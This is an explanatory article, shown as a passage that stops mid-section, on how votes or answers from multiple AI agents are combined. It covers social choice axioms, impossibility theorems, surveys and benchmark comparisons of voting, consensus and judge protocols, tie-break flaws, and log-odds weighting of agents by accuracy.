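# Learned and designed rules for collective decisions among AI agents

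## What is an aggregation rule, and what makes one learned rather than designed?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task for a user over several steps. Developers often run several agents on the same problem. For example, five copies of a model might answer one exam question, or a team of software agents might have to settle on one plan. An aggregation rule is whatever turns the agents' separate outputs into a single result. The rule is designed if a person specified it in advance, trained if it came from training on data or reward, and emergent if it arose from the way the agents influence one another without anyone specifying it or training for it directly.

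Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, provides a way to compare such rules. It began in the eighteenth century with two Frenchmen, the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who disagreed about how a group should choose among more than two candidates. The American economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field its modern form in 1951. Its definitions assume only that voters cast ballots, so the same definitions apply to AI agents.

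### Profiles and rules

A profile is the complete list of the agents' ballots in one decision. A ballot may be a single vote, a full ranking of the options, an answer, or a numerical estimate. An aggregation rule is a function that assigns a collective decision to each profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that the rule is the mapping itself, not the instructions for computing it. Two programs that return the same decision on every profile therefore implement the same rule, even if one is ten lines of counting code and the other is a neural network.

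In principle, any rule can be written as a table that lists the outcome for each profile. Three agents who vote on two options, with no abstentions, can produce 2³ = 8 profiles. If the outcome may also be a tie, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to fill in the eight rows, each of which is a different rule. For 25 agents who each rank three options, the table needs 6²⁵ rows, about 28 billion billion, which is too many to fill in by hand. A designer uses a formula instead, and a trained network stores its answers implicitly in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output.

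Three formulas for combining rankings are common. Plurality elects the option ranked first most often. With m options, the Borda count gives an option m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for last place, and elects the option with the highest total. Copeland's rule compares every pair of options by majority vote and elects the option that wins the most comparisons. If one option beats every other in these comparisons, it is called the Condorcet winner, and Copeland's rule always elects it.

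Suppose that 25 agents rank three options as follows.

| Number of agents | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 5 | A, C, B |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 6 | B, C, A |
| 8 | C, B, A |

The three rules elect three different options.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 4 + 5 = 9 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 8 | A |
| Borda (points) | 9×2 + 2×1 = 20 | 8×2 + 12×1 = 28 | 8×2 + 11×1 = 27 | B |
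| Copeland (contests won) | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |

In head-to-head contests, B beats A by 16 (2 + 6 + 8) to 9, C beats A by 14 (6 + 8) to 11, and C beats B by 13 (5 + 8) to 12. C wins both of its contests, so it is the Condorcet winner. A loses both of its contests, and 14 of the 25 agents rank it last, but it wins under plurality because plurality counts only first choices.

The choice between B and C is harder. C would beat any challenger in a head-to-head vote. But B loses to C by only one vote and beats A by a wider margin than C does. The Borda count adds up the votes an option receives in these pairwise contests, so B gets 28 points, 16 from its votes against A and 12 from its votes against C. Condorcet and Borda argued over cases like this one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the debate as still unsettled.

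Weighted majority lets some agents' votes count for more than others'. With two options, agent i's vote vᵢ is 1 for the first option and −1 for the second, and its weight is wᵢ. The group chooses the first option if w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ is above zero and the second if it is below zero, and a sum of zero is a tie. An agent's influence need not match its weight, so interpreting learned weights requires checking which decisions they change. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the first agent decides every outcome. With weights of 1.5, 1 and 1, any two agents outvote the third, so the decision is the same as under equal weights on all eight vote profiles.

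### The axioms

Since the rules give different results, theorists compare them by their axioms, which are properties that a rule may be required to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes that Arrow considered his own axioms value judgments rather than self-evident truths. Requiring any one of them means giving up something else.

Anonymity means that the outcome does not change when voters swap ballots. Suppose one of the six BCA agents has three votes under plurality, so B wins with 10. If that agent trades ballots with one of the CBA agents, C wins with 10 instead, so the rule is not anonymous. Neutrality is the same idea applied to options. If the options are renamed, the outcome changes only by the same renaming. A rule that keeps plan A unless two thirds of the agents vote for plan B violates neutrality, since 15 of 25 votes are enough for A to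 win but not for B.

The Pareto principle requires that an option not win if every voter prefers the same alternative to it. Voting in rounds can violate this principle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three voters rank four options BDCA, ABDC and CABD, and a chair holds votes between pairs of options. A beats B, then C beats A, then D beats C, each by two votes to one. D wins although all three voters prefer B to D.

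Monotonicity requires that a winning option not lose because a voter ranks it higher. Plurality with a runoff, in which the two options with the most first places go on to a second vote, violates this requirement. Suppose that of 17 voters, 6 rank the options ABC, 5 CAB, 4 BCA and 2 BAC. A and B reach the runoff, and A wins 11 to 6. If the two BAC voters move A up to first place, the runoff is between A and C, and C wins 9 to 8.

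Condorcet consistency requires the rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Plurality and Borda both violate it on the 25-agent profile. Independence requires that the collective order of two options depend only on how the voters order those two. Borda violates this too. Suppose the two BAC agents move A to the bottom of their ballots, giving BCA. No agent has changed its order of B and C, yet C rises from 27 points to 29 and overtakes B, which stays at 28. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives a weaker form of independence that Borda does satisfy, which lets the collective order of B and C also depend on how many options each ballot places between them.

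Non-dictatorship requires that no agent's strict preferences always become the group's; a system that always returns the first agent's ranking violates it. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences. Borda is not strategyproof. Suppose it breaks ties in favour of C. If one CBA agent in the original profile reports CAB instead, B loses a point and ties with C at 27, so the tie-break elects C, the agent's first choice.

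Plurality, Borda and Copeland satisfy anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle on every profile, but each violates independence on some. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) set this out in *Learning How to Vote with Principles* before applying the same axioms to neural networks. Their definitions allow several options to win together, which matters because a rule that must name one winner cannot always satisfy both anonymity and neutrality. Suppose three agents rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, and the rule picks A. If A is renamed B, B is renamed C and C is renamed A, neutrality requires the winner to become B. But the renamed ballots are the same three ballots in a different order, so anonymity requires the winner to remain A. A group of agents that has to return exactly one answer therefore needs a tie-break, and a fixed tie-break favours some agent or some option.

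### Two impossibility theorems

With two options, the axioms are compatible. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that accepts every profile, is anonymous and neutral, and responds positively to votes, meaning that switching a vote toward an option never hurts that option and breaks a tie in its favour.

With three options trouble starts. The profile ABC, BCA, CAB already shows it: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time by two to one, so head-to-head majorities go round in a circle and there is no Condorcet winner. Arrow proved that the fault does not lie with majority voting in particular. His theorem concerns rules that turn a profile of rankings, in which ties may occur, into a collective relation among the options. For a finite group of two or more agents and at least three options, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

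- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every logically possible profile of complete and transitive rankings. (Complete means that the ranking compares every pair of options; transitive means that whoever puts x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also puts x at least as high as z.)
- Ordering: the collective relation is itself always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if every agent strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x strictly above y.
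- Independence: if every agent orders x and y in the same way in two profiles, the group orders x and y in the same way in both.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no agent such that, on every profile and for every pair, the group strictly prefers x to y whenever that agent does.

Familiar rules violate different conditions. Head-to-head majority voting violates only ordering, and Borda violates independence. A fixed ranking that ignores the agents violates only weak Pareto. Weak Pareto applies to the whole collective ranking and is more demanding than the principle for winners defined above. Plurality satisfies the principle for winners but violates weak Pareto, because if no agent ranks B or C first, the two tie at zero even when every agent prefers B to C.

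The second theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, is about rules that pick winners from rankings. No such rule meets all of the following:

- Universal domain, as before.
- Resoluteness: the rule always names exactly one winner.
- Range: at least three different options win on some profile or other.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no agent for whom the winner is always at least as good as every other option in that range.
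- Strategyproofness: on no profile can an agent, by submitting a false ranking, obtain a winner that it strictly prefers to the one its true ranking would produce.

Both theorems also apply to learned rules. They cover every function of the stated type, and a trained network that takes in rankings and outputs a winner or a ranking computes one of these functions. Training only changes which function the network computes, so a larger network or more data cannot produce an exception. Hornischer and Terzopoulou start from this limit and look for networks that violate the axioms as seldom as possible.

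The theorems don't show how often rules fail. They would hold even if a rule failed on only one profile in a billion, but some failures are far more common. Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite a calculation for three voters and three options in which an anonymous rule satisfies independence between 1.3% and 25.5% of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seven voters with five options produce a majority cycle in 21.5% of cases if all rankings are equally likely, though it also cites work that treats this assumption as a worst case.

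Training can shift the failures to rare profiles, which amounts to relaxing universal domain. Designed rules can also benefit from relaxing it. Suppose the options lie on a line, such as low, medium and high spending, and each agent likes an option less the further it lies from the agent's favourite on either side. With an odd number of agents, head-to-head majorities then never cycle, and the median agent's favourite is the Condorcet winner. A median rule is also strategyproof on such profiles.

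Richer ballots can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result, and here too the gain comes from the input rather than the learning. If agents grade the options instead of ranking them, ordering the options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, reformulated for grades. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the agents need a common language of grades. If their thresholds for "good" can differ widely, the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a similar impossibility result applies. The same problem can arise when a network takes confidence scores from several different models, since 90% from one model may not mean the same as 90% from another.

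### Preferences and facts

Whether any of the three winners in the 25-agent example is the right one depends on what the ballots express. If each agent acts for a different user and A, B and C are dates for a meeting, the ballots express preferences. No date is correct, and we can judge the rule only by how it treats the agents and the options. If A, B and C are instead possible causes of a server failure, the ballots express judgments about a fact. One of the causes may be the true one whatever the agents think, and we can measure how often the rule selects it. Voting theory has long distinguished these two aims as procedural and epistemic. Condorcet's jury theorem, by which large groups of independent, better-than-random voters are almost certain to be right, belongs to the epistemic side.

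An axiom can be close to indispensable for one aim and harmful for the other. Anonymity is the clearest case. Among users with competing wishes it expresses equal treatment. Among agents that diagnose a fault it may throw information away. Take three agents that err independently on a yes-or-no question, one right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. Their majority is right 79.2% of the time, so a dictatorship of the best agent does better by almost eleven percentage points. (The best weights for a group depend on how reliable its members are.)

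Neutrality can also reduce accuracy. Suppose that 1% of payments are fraudulent and three independent agents each judge a payment correctly 90% of the time, whether or not it is fraudulent. A simple majority misjudges 2.8% of payments. A rule that calls a payment fraudulent only when all three agents agree misjudges about 0.4%, because fraud is rare. However, it misses 27.1% of frauds, compared with 2.8% under majority rule, and whether that is acceptable depends on what a missed fraud costs.

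The Pareto principle is hard to dispute for preferences, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his own chance of winning. The principle is much less convincing for facts. Agents that share a source of error can be unanimous and wrong, and if they all copy a few opinion leaders, their joint verdict is no more reliable than that of a small number of independent agents. A rule that lets a calculation overturn a unanimous answer violates the principle, but may be better because it does.

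Independence also looks different if the ballots are noisy readings of some true order of merit, because using "irrelevant" options is then a strength. When the two BAC agents moved A below C, they lifted C over B, which seemed a defect because their opinion of B and C had not changed. But C now beats A on two more ballots, and under this assumption that is evidence about C. The mathematician H. Peyton Young showed that one can view the Borda count as a maximum likelihood estimator of the best option, meaning that it picks the option under which the observed ballots are most probable.

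Strategyproofness can matter even when agents have no conflicting preferences and all want the correct answer. An agent whose vote counts only when the others are evenly split can sometimes infer from the split that its own evidence is misleading. It then helps the group more by voting against that evidence.

Research on trained rules often uses "accuracy" to mean agreement with a designed rule. For example, a network that Hornischer and Terzopoulou train to imitate Borda is fully accurate, in their strict sense, when it returns the same set of winners as Borda on every test profile. This does not show that the winners are correct. The ballots may express only tastes, in which case no winner is true or false, and if they concern facts, a perfect imitation repeats any errors Borda makes.

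### Who or what fixes the rule

The terms "designed", "trained" and "emergent" describe where a rule comes from, not what kind of function it is. The same function could in principle arise in any of the three ways, and the same axioms apply to it however it arose.

A program that asks five agents a multiple-choice question and returns the most frequent answer uses a designed rule. Its developer fixes the rule, including the tie-break, before any agent answers. Anyone can read the code and prove things about it. Reordering the votes doesn't change the counts, so, apart from the tie-break, the rule is anonymous on every profile. The same instructions also work for seven agents or seventy.

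Hornischer and Terzopoulou's trained rule encodes a profile P as a list of numbers e(P), passes it through a network f with weights w, and decodes the output into a set of winners. The rule is F(P) = d(f(e(P))), where d is the decoding step. In one of their set-ups, the simplest network has 193,285 weights and accepts at most 55 voters and 5 options. Once training ends, the weights fix the rule. The weights result from the training examples, the network's architecture, the procedure for adjusting the weights, and the loss function, which is the measure of error that training reduces. People chose all of these, but no one chose the winner on any particular new profile. To find out whether such a rule is anonymous, one generally has to test it on samples.

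A rule can be partly designed and partly trained. One of the networks in the same study first turns each ranking into a list of numbers and averages these lists, which makes it anonymous by construction, whatever the training data. Weighted majority with learned weights is another mixture, a designed formula with trained parameters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of learned mechanisms for collective decisions, describes this as a general pattern in which axioms become features of the architecture or terms in the loss function. An architecture can guarantee a property, but a loss term only penalises violations during training, and An and Du warn that such soft constraints may fail silently.

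A group can follow an emergent rule that differs from the rule designed for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Zelig, a perfect conformist who sits on a committee of three and adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. The committee decides by majority vote. Two of the three ballots are always identical, so Zelig is always on the winning side and formally counts as a dictator, although he only ever follows. If the same colleague sits next to Zelig at every meeting, that colleague's opinion settles every vote. The rule is still majority voting, which is anonymous, as a function of the ballots cast, but it is a dictatorship of the colleague as a function of the opinions members held beforehand. No one wrote down or trained for this second rule. It results from the seating plan and Zelig's conformity. In a group of AI agents, it would result from which agent reads whose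 answer, in what order, and how readily it gives way.

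## Which rules do designers give to groups of AI agents, and how much does the choice matter?

Most designers either let one agent decide or have the agents vote by plurality. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveys 52 systems in which several language models work together. In 23 of them, a single agent makes the final decision (in one case, a small group does). Another 13 use plurality voting or a variant of it, and all of these count only each agent's first choice. One system maximises a numerical payoff. The other 15 have no rule for collective decisions or do not specify one, for instance because the agents work in a fixed sequence or because a human decides.

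Zhao and colleagues call the largest group "dictatorial", but the agent in charge is usually a leader, judge or planner that may consult the others before it decides. It is a dictator only in the sense that the group's decision always matches its final opinion. That opinion could depend on the other agents' answers in almost any way, and if the agent always sides with the majority, the result is majority voting. The plurality group is also mixed, since five of its 13 systems require consensus and three play games such as Werewolf, whose rules prescribe a vote.

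The survey describes systems from 2023 and early 2024. Later works give no comparable count but describe much the same rules. *AgentCDM* (2025) divides existing methods into decisions by one agent and decisions by vote. Tillmann's *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) found that most systems use majority voting, a judge or consensus. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) used consensus, majority voting and voting weighted by the agents' stated confidence.

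*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, offers simple majority, weighted voting, a quorum rule and the Delphi method. In the Delphi method, agents vote, see the anonymous results and revise their votes until they converge. The handbook's definitions are short and leave gaps that developers have to fill. Simple majority requires more than 50% of the votes, but in the 25-agent example of the previous section no option has more than nine first places, so none wins. The quorum rule accepts a decision once k of n agents support it, so two rival options can each reach the quorum if k is half of n or less.

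### Different ways of counting the same ballots

Zhao and colleagues built GEDI to widen the choice of rules. This software module collects a full ranking of the options from each agent, applies a voting rule and returns a collective ranking. Besides plurality and Borda, it offers four rules that the previous section did not cover. On the 25-agent profile, plurality elects A, Borda elects B and Copeland elects C. The four additional rules give the following results.

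| Rule | Procedure | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Bucklin | Count first places. If no option has the support of more than half the agents, add second places, then third places, until one does. | B |
| Instant runoff | Eliminate the option with the fewest first places, pass its ballots to the agents' next choices, and repeat. | B or C |
| Minimax | Elect the option whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. | C |
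| Ranked pairs | Accept head-to-head results from the most frequent preference to the least, ignoring any that contradict those already accepted. | C |

The instant-runoff winner here depends on the tie-break, because B and C tie for the fewest first places with eight each. C beats A by 14 to 11 if B drops out, and B beats A by 16 to 9 if C drops out.

Zhao and colleagues then measured how much such differences matter in practice. Ten copies of one model independently ranked the answer options for each question in three multiple-choice tests: 5,700 questions from MMLU (which covers 57 subjects), 1,400 from the harder MMLU-Pro, and 1,172 science questions from ARC-Challenge. They tested eight models of the time, from small open ones to GPT-4. The baseline was one randomly chosen agent's ranking.

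Whether voting helped depended mostly on the model. On MMLU, plurality raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75.6% to 82.5%, but Qwen-1.5 110B's only from 72.8% to 72.9%. The choice of rule mattered much less. Across the 24 combinations of model and test, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst of the six rules (plurality, Borda and the four in the table) was half a percentage point, and the gap exceeded one point in only four combinations. The largest gap, 2.3 points for Llama 3 8B on MMLU-Pro, was a difference of about six questions, because this model's agents produced a complete set of valid rankings for only 261 of the 1,400 questions.

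Such small gaps are to be expected from copies of the same model. If more than half of the agents rank an option first, plurality, Bucklin, instant runoff, minimax and ranked pairs all elect it, so these five rules can disagree only when there is no such majority. Borda can elect a different option even when there is one. If six agents report ABC and four report BCA, A gets 12 points and B gets 14, so B wins although six of the ten agents rank A first. More varied agents would split more often, so the rules could disagree more often, but Zhao and colleagues did not test groups that mix models.

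The rules differ more when the group needs a shortlist than when it needs one answer. Borda and ranked pairs were better than plurality at keeping wrong options out of the top places, which makes sense because plurality ignores how voters rank options below first place. But plurality was no worse than the more elaborate rules when the researchers replaced some of the ten GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 voters with agents that voted at random. Most rules held up until about four voters had been replaced.

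Changing what the agents submit had larger effects than changing how the module counts it. When Llama 3 8B agents scored the options of ARC-Challenge instead of ranking them, accuracy was 44.4%, against 70.0% to 71.6% for the six ranking-based rules. GPT-4, in contrast, handled scores well. Zhao and colleagues also let an extra agent read all ten rankings and decide alone. It was less accurate than plurality in 18 of the 24 combinations, even though it had the same ballots and cost an additional call to the model. (Models trained for this job are a different matter.)

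### Voting, consensus and judges

The agents in GEDI never talk to one another. In the master's thesis *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) compared rules that follow or steer a discussion. Three copies of a Llama 3 model took turns speaking, each with a different persona suited to the question, such as a choir conductor or a music journalist.

Under the consensus protocols, one agent proposes an answer, and each later agent either agrees, or objects and offers an improvement. The discussion ends once enough agents in a row agree, and the program extracts the answer from the last agent's message. The threshold is 50% of the agents for majority consensus, 66% for supermajority consensus and 100% for unanimity.

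In the voting protocols, the agents discuss for three rounds, each write a final answer, and then vote on the answers. In simple voting, each agent picks one answer. In ranked voting, each agent ranks the answers, and the one with the best combined rank wins, much as in a Borda count. Cumulative voting lets an agent divide a fixed number of points among the answers, and approval voting lets it approve any number of them. If there is a tie, the agents discuss for another round and vote again.

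The judge protocol also begins with three rounds and a final answer from each agent. A new agent without a persona then reads these answers and writes the group's answer.

Kaesberg ran the protocols on samples of seven tests, three times each. The table gives average scores, with the 8-billion-parameter model's score before the slash and the 70-billion-parameter model's after it. "Single model" means one copy that reasons step by step. The voting column leaves out approval voting, which mostly failed to reach decisions.

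| Test | Single model | Voting | Judge | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 / 75.5 | 51.7 / 73.8 | 53.7 / 72.2 | 54.0 / 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 32.2 / 60.8 | 31.1 / 54.6 | 33.5 / 58.0 | 36.0 / 57.2 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 29.9 / 45.9 | 29.7 / 44.6 | 27.6 / 42.9 | 31.0 / 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (finding answers in a text) | 53.8 / 68.0 | 56.7 / 69.9 | 57.2 / 65.7 | 43.6 / 56.4 |
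| StrategyQA (questions with several steps) | 55.5 / 78.2 | 58.6 / 80.5 | 53.7 / 82.9 | 58.4 / 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 / 66.8 | 54.8 / 59.6 | 59.3 / 64.2 | 28.4 / 60.9 |
| Level-5 mathematics | 8.7 / 26.7 | 8.4 / 12.0 | 9.2 / 19.2 | 9.7 / 23.2 |

Kaesberg concludes that consensus suits tests of knowledge while voting and judges suit tests of logic. The results only partly support this. With the smaller model, consensus beats voting on all three knowledge tests, by 1.3 to 4.9 points. With the larger model, voting beats consensus on MMLU, a knowledge test, and consensus scores almost twice as high as voting in mathematics, which is surely a test of logic. Voting's 26-point advantage on the murder mysteries appears only with the smaller model, which had trouble following the instructions in the single-model and consensus settings.

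Many of the other gaps are no larger than the noise. With three agents, thresholds of 50% and 66% both require two agents to agree, so majority and supermajority consensus are in effect the same rule. Their scores still differ by up to 3.9 points (58.2 and 54.3 on SQuAD 2.0 with the larger model), so a difference of that size between two other protocols is weak evidence that one is better.

Voting's 13-point lead over consensus on SQuAD 2.0 is well above this level and appears with both models. Some questions in this test have no answer in the accompanying text, and the agents are supposed to say so. Consensus did better than voting on those questions and worse on the rest. Voting came out ahead overall because the sample contained more answerable questions, so a different mix could reverse the order.

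The protocols also differ in cost. Voting and the judge took roughly 15 times as much computing time as the single model, and consensus about five times as much, though these timings include waiting. On four of the seven tests, no protocol gave the larger model a better score than it achieved alone. (Whether discussion adds anything to a plain vote is a separate question.)

A judge can return an answer that no vote could produce. In one of Kaesberg's examples, agents were asked which local choir has sung at a concert hall in Southampton. Two agents named the Philharmonic Choir, which was the expected answer, and one named the Choral Society. The judge answered with both. Combining answers is useful when each agent has part of the answer, but here it added a second name to the majority's correct answer.

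Combining a judge's ranking with a vote may work better than replacing the vote with the judge. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) gave each of k candidate answers the weight (k − i)ᵗ, where i is its place in a judge's ranking and t sets how strongly the ranking counts. At t = 0 every candidate has equal weight and the rule is an ordinary vote. With t between 2 and 4, accuracy was about 71%, seven points above majority voting on the same candidates. This gain is many times the typical gap between GEDI's rules, plausibly because the judge adds information about the reasoning behind each answer, while a different counting rule only recounts the same votes. The judge's first choice alone was less reliable. On questions where the majority was right, majority voting did better than the judge's top pick in 17.6% of cases and worse in 8.7%.

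### When no answer is correct

Unlike the tasks in these experiments, tutoring usually has no answer key, because several replies to a struggling student may be reasonable. The system still has to send one. In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had four agents with different priorities choose the reply. One breaks the task into steps (scaffolding), one corrects misconceptions, one keeps the student motivated and one prompts the student to reflect on their own thinking (metacognition). Each agent proposes a reply, reviews all four proposals without knowing who wrote them, revises its own and votes. Qiu and Gill ran 1,200 interactions with language models playing the students, with 240 under each of simple, ranked, cumulative and approval voting, and 240 with a single tutor.

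Qiu and Gill report that the winner "flipped" in 56% of tutoring turns under cumulative voting, 59% under ranked, 64% under approval and 70% under simple voting. A flip means that the final winner differed from the leader of a trial vote, held under the same rule before the agents revised their proposals. The percentages therefore reflect the revisions and any randomness in how the agents vote, not how often the choice of rule changes the winner. Measuring that would require applying several rules to the same proposals and preferences, but Qiu and Gill ran each rule in separate interactions.

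Which agents win is better evidence that the rule matters. The metacognition agent won 113 of 236 turns under cumulative voting (48%) but only 43 of 223 under ranked voting (19%), a gap much too large for chance. The tie-break cannot explain the gap, because metacognition comes last in the fixed order of roles that Qiu and Gill use to settle persistent ties, and so never wins one. A student would therefore get noticeably different kinds of help under the two rules.

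It is unclear which rule helps students most. Approval voting produced the largest gain on science questions and the smallest on programming tasks, but each condition had only about 60 interactions for science and 38 for programming. Qiu and Gill treat these outcomes as descriptive.

### Proofs and working programs

If accuracy seldom separates the designed rules, their main attraction is that people can inspect them and prove what they do before any agent votes. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) provides a simple case. Each of N agents assigns a probability πᵢ(y) to every option y, and the rule takes the average:

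P(y) = (π₁(y) + … + π_N(y)) / N

The average of the agents' probabilities satisfies anonymity, because the order of the terms does not affect a sum, and neutrality, because renaming the options only renames the averages. If every agent gives some option at least as much probability as any other, then so does the average. The paper also shows that if no agent's probabilities are off by more than 0.05, an option that leads by more than 0.10 stays in the lead. These results hold whatever models the agents run on.

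But a proof covers only the function it describes, and a working program does more than compute that function. When two averages are equal, for example, the program must still return one answer. In Kaesberg's framework, if the agents are still tied when the discussion reaches its maximum length, the group returns the first agent's answer. (One passage of the thesis names the last agent instead, which causes the same problem.) Suppose three agents answer X, Y and Z and each votes for its own answer. The group returns X. If the first two agents exchange everything they submitted, each answer still has one vote, but the group returns Y. This violates anonymity, because swapping two agents changed the outcome. If one treats the three answers as a fixed list of options and looks only at the votes, the tie-break instead violates neutrality, because it favours whichever option comes first on the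 list.

The tie-break rarely matters with simple voting, because under 1% of MMLU discussions needed the fifth and last round. With approval voting, the agents tended to approve of most answers, so the totals were often equal, and 59% of MMLU discussions with the smaller model and 89% with the larger one ran to the last round. The larger model's accuracy was 50.2% with approval voting, compared with 75.5% with simple voting. The tie-break alone can hardly explain so large a drop, since a single copy of the model scores 72.7% even without step-by-step reasoning. Something else in the procedure probably failed as well.

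Kaesberg's agents also vote for one another's numbered solutions, and the program counts votes for identical solutions separately. Suppose the first agent answers Y, the other two answer X, and each votes for its own solution. The vote is a three-way tie, and if the tie persists, the group returns Y, although majority rule would have elected X. Merging identical answers before the vote would prevent this.

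Other tie-breaks have their own drawbacks. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a test of whether models vote dishonestly to get a better result, resolves ties by a fixed order of the options. This preserves anonymity but violates neutrality. The tutoring system's order of roles does the same, at least as a function of the votes cast. It settled between 3% and 14% of final votes, depending on the voting rule. Drawing lots gives every agent and option an equal chance, but the same ballots may then produce different decisions. Tillmann's review mentions the common advice to use an odd number of agents. This prevents ties only if there are two options and no agent abstains.

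Ballot format can cause problems before votes are counted. Kaesberg's prompt for ranked voting lists the answers as Solutions 1, 2 and 3, but gives "0 2 1" as an example ranking. An agent that follows the list and one that follows the example could write the same numbers and mean different answers. The GEDI experiments excluded a question if any of its ten rankings was malformed, so a single agent could prevent a decision. For Llama 3 8B, this removed about two thirds of the MMLU questions. The designer of a deployed system would have to decide what happens when a ranking is malformed, and that decision would be part of the aggregation rule.

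Language models' votes can also depend on the order in which they see the options, according to earlier work cited by Kaesberg. In one example from Kaesberg's thesis, three agents ranked three answers with the same content, and all of them kept the order of the list. This tendency can favour the first answer even if the votes are counted neutrally. Qiu and Gill reduce this risk by shuffling the proposals and hiding who wrote them before each vote.

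## When should some agents' votes count for more, and how are the weights learned?

The case for giving every agent one equal vote on a factual question rests on a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of agents vote on a question with two possible answers, each agent is right with the same probability p above 1/2, and the agents err independently. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of agents and approaches 1. If p is 0.6, a majority of three agents is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%.

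AI agents rarely meet these conditions. Different models have different accuracies, and their errors tend to coincide even if they never see one another's answers. Secret ballots prevent voters from influencing one another but do not make their votes statistically independent, because shared evidence or a shared way of thinking can mislead them all at once (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Discussion adds another kind of dependence because agents then give weight to one another's opinions. Unequal accuracy is easier to handle, since it has an exact solution when errors are independent.

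### The log-odds weight

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand and that agent i is right with probability pᵢ whichever answer is true. A yes vote from this agent is pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as probable if the true answer is yes as if it is no. For a no vote, the ratio is the other way up. With independent errors, Bayes' rule multiplies these ratios:

P(yes | votes) / P(no | votes) = [product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over the yes voters] × [product of (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ over the no voters]

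Yes is the more probable answer if the result exceeds 1. Taking (natural) logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the group should answer yes if

w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ > 0, where wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

and vᵢ is 1 for a yes vote and −1 for a no vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives this derivation for language models. The result is weighted majority voting with a specific choice of weights, and no other function of the votes is right more often, since this one picks the more probable answer on every profile. An agent that guesses at random gets a weight of zero. An agent that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the answer it gives.

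If one answer is more common than the other, the rule adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the sum. This explains the fraud example from the first section, where 1% of payments are fraudulent and three agents are each right 90% of the time. Each vote has a weight of 2.20, and the prior contributes log(0.01/0.99) = −4.60. Two votes for fraud and one against give a total of −2.40, and three votes for fraud give 2.00, so the best rule requires a unanimous vote to call a payment fraudulent. The prior term also makes the rule violate neutrality.

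With K possible answers and errors spread evenly across the wrong ones, the weight becomes log((K − 1)pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). The option whose supporters have the largest total weight wins. An agent with 60% accuracy gets a weight of 0.41 on a yes-or-no question but 1.50 on a question with four options. Agents that err independently seldom choose the same one of three wrong options, so their agreement is stronger evidence when there are four options.

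### Three agents, one of them much better

The first section described three agents with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whose majority vote is right 79.2% of the time. Their optimal weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker agents' weights add up to only 0.81, so the first agent decides every question and the group is right 90% of the time.

Six agents of accuracy 0.6 must all agree to outvote the first agent, since five have a total weight of 2.03 and six have 2.43. Adding these six improves accuracy only a little, because they seldom all disagree with the first. Under the optimal weights, the group of seven is right 90.1% of the time, compared with 79.3% under a simple majority.

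The most accurate rule for the original three agents is thus a dictatorship, and it violates anonymity as well. By May's theorem, any rule for two options that improves on simple majority must give up anonymity, neutrality or positive responsiveness. Here the votes concern a fact, and the first agent's vote is simply better evidence than the other two combined. The rule does treat agents alike in one respect, because swapping two agents' accuracies along with their votes changes nothing. (Whether agents that talk to one another defer to a known expert is another matter.)

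Agents with unequal accuracies should sometimes have equal influence. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the optimal weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 1.39. Any two agents can outvote the third, so the optimal rule is simple majority, which is anonymous and right 92.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the best agent. More generally, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the optimally weighted group is more accurate than its best member if that member's weight is smaller than the sum of the others'.

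### Learning the weights

The formula needs each agent's accuracy, which can be estimated by testing the agents on questions with known answers. But a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. An agent that gets 18 of 20 questions right might have a true accuracy from about 70% to 97%, so its proper weight could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.5. An agent that gets all 20 right would receive an infinite weight, and its vote alone would decide every outcome.

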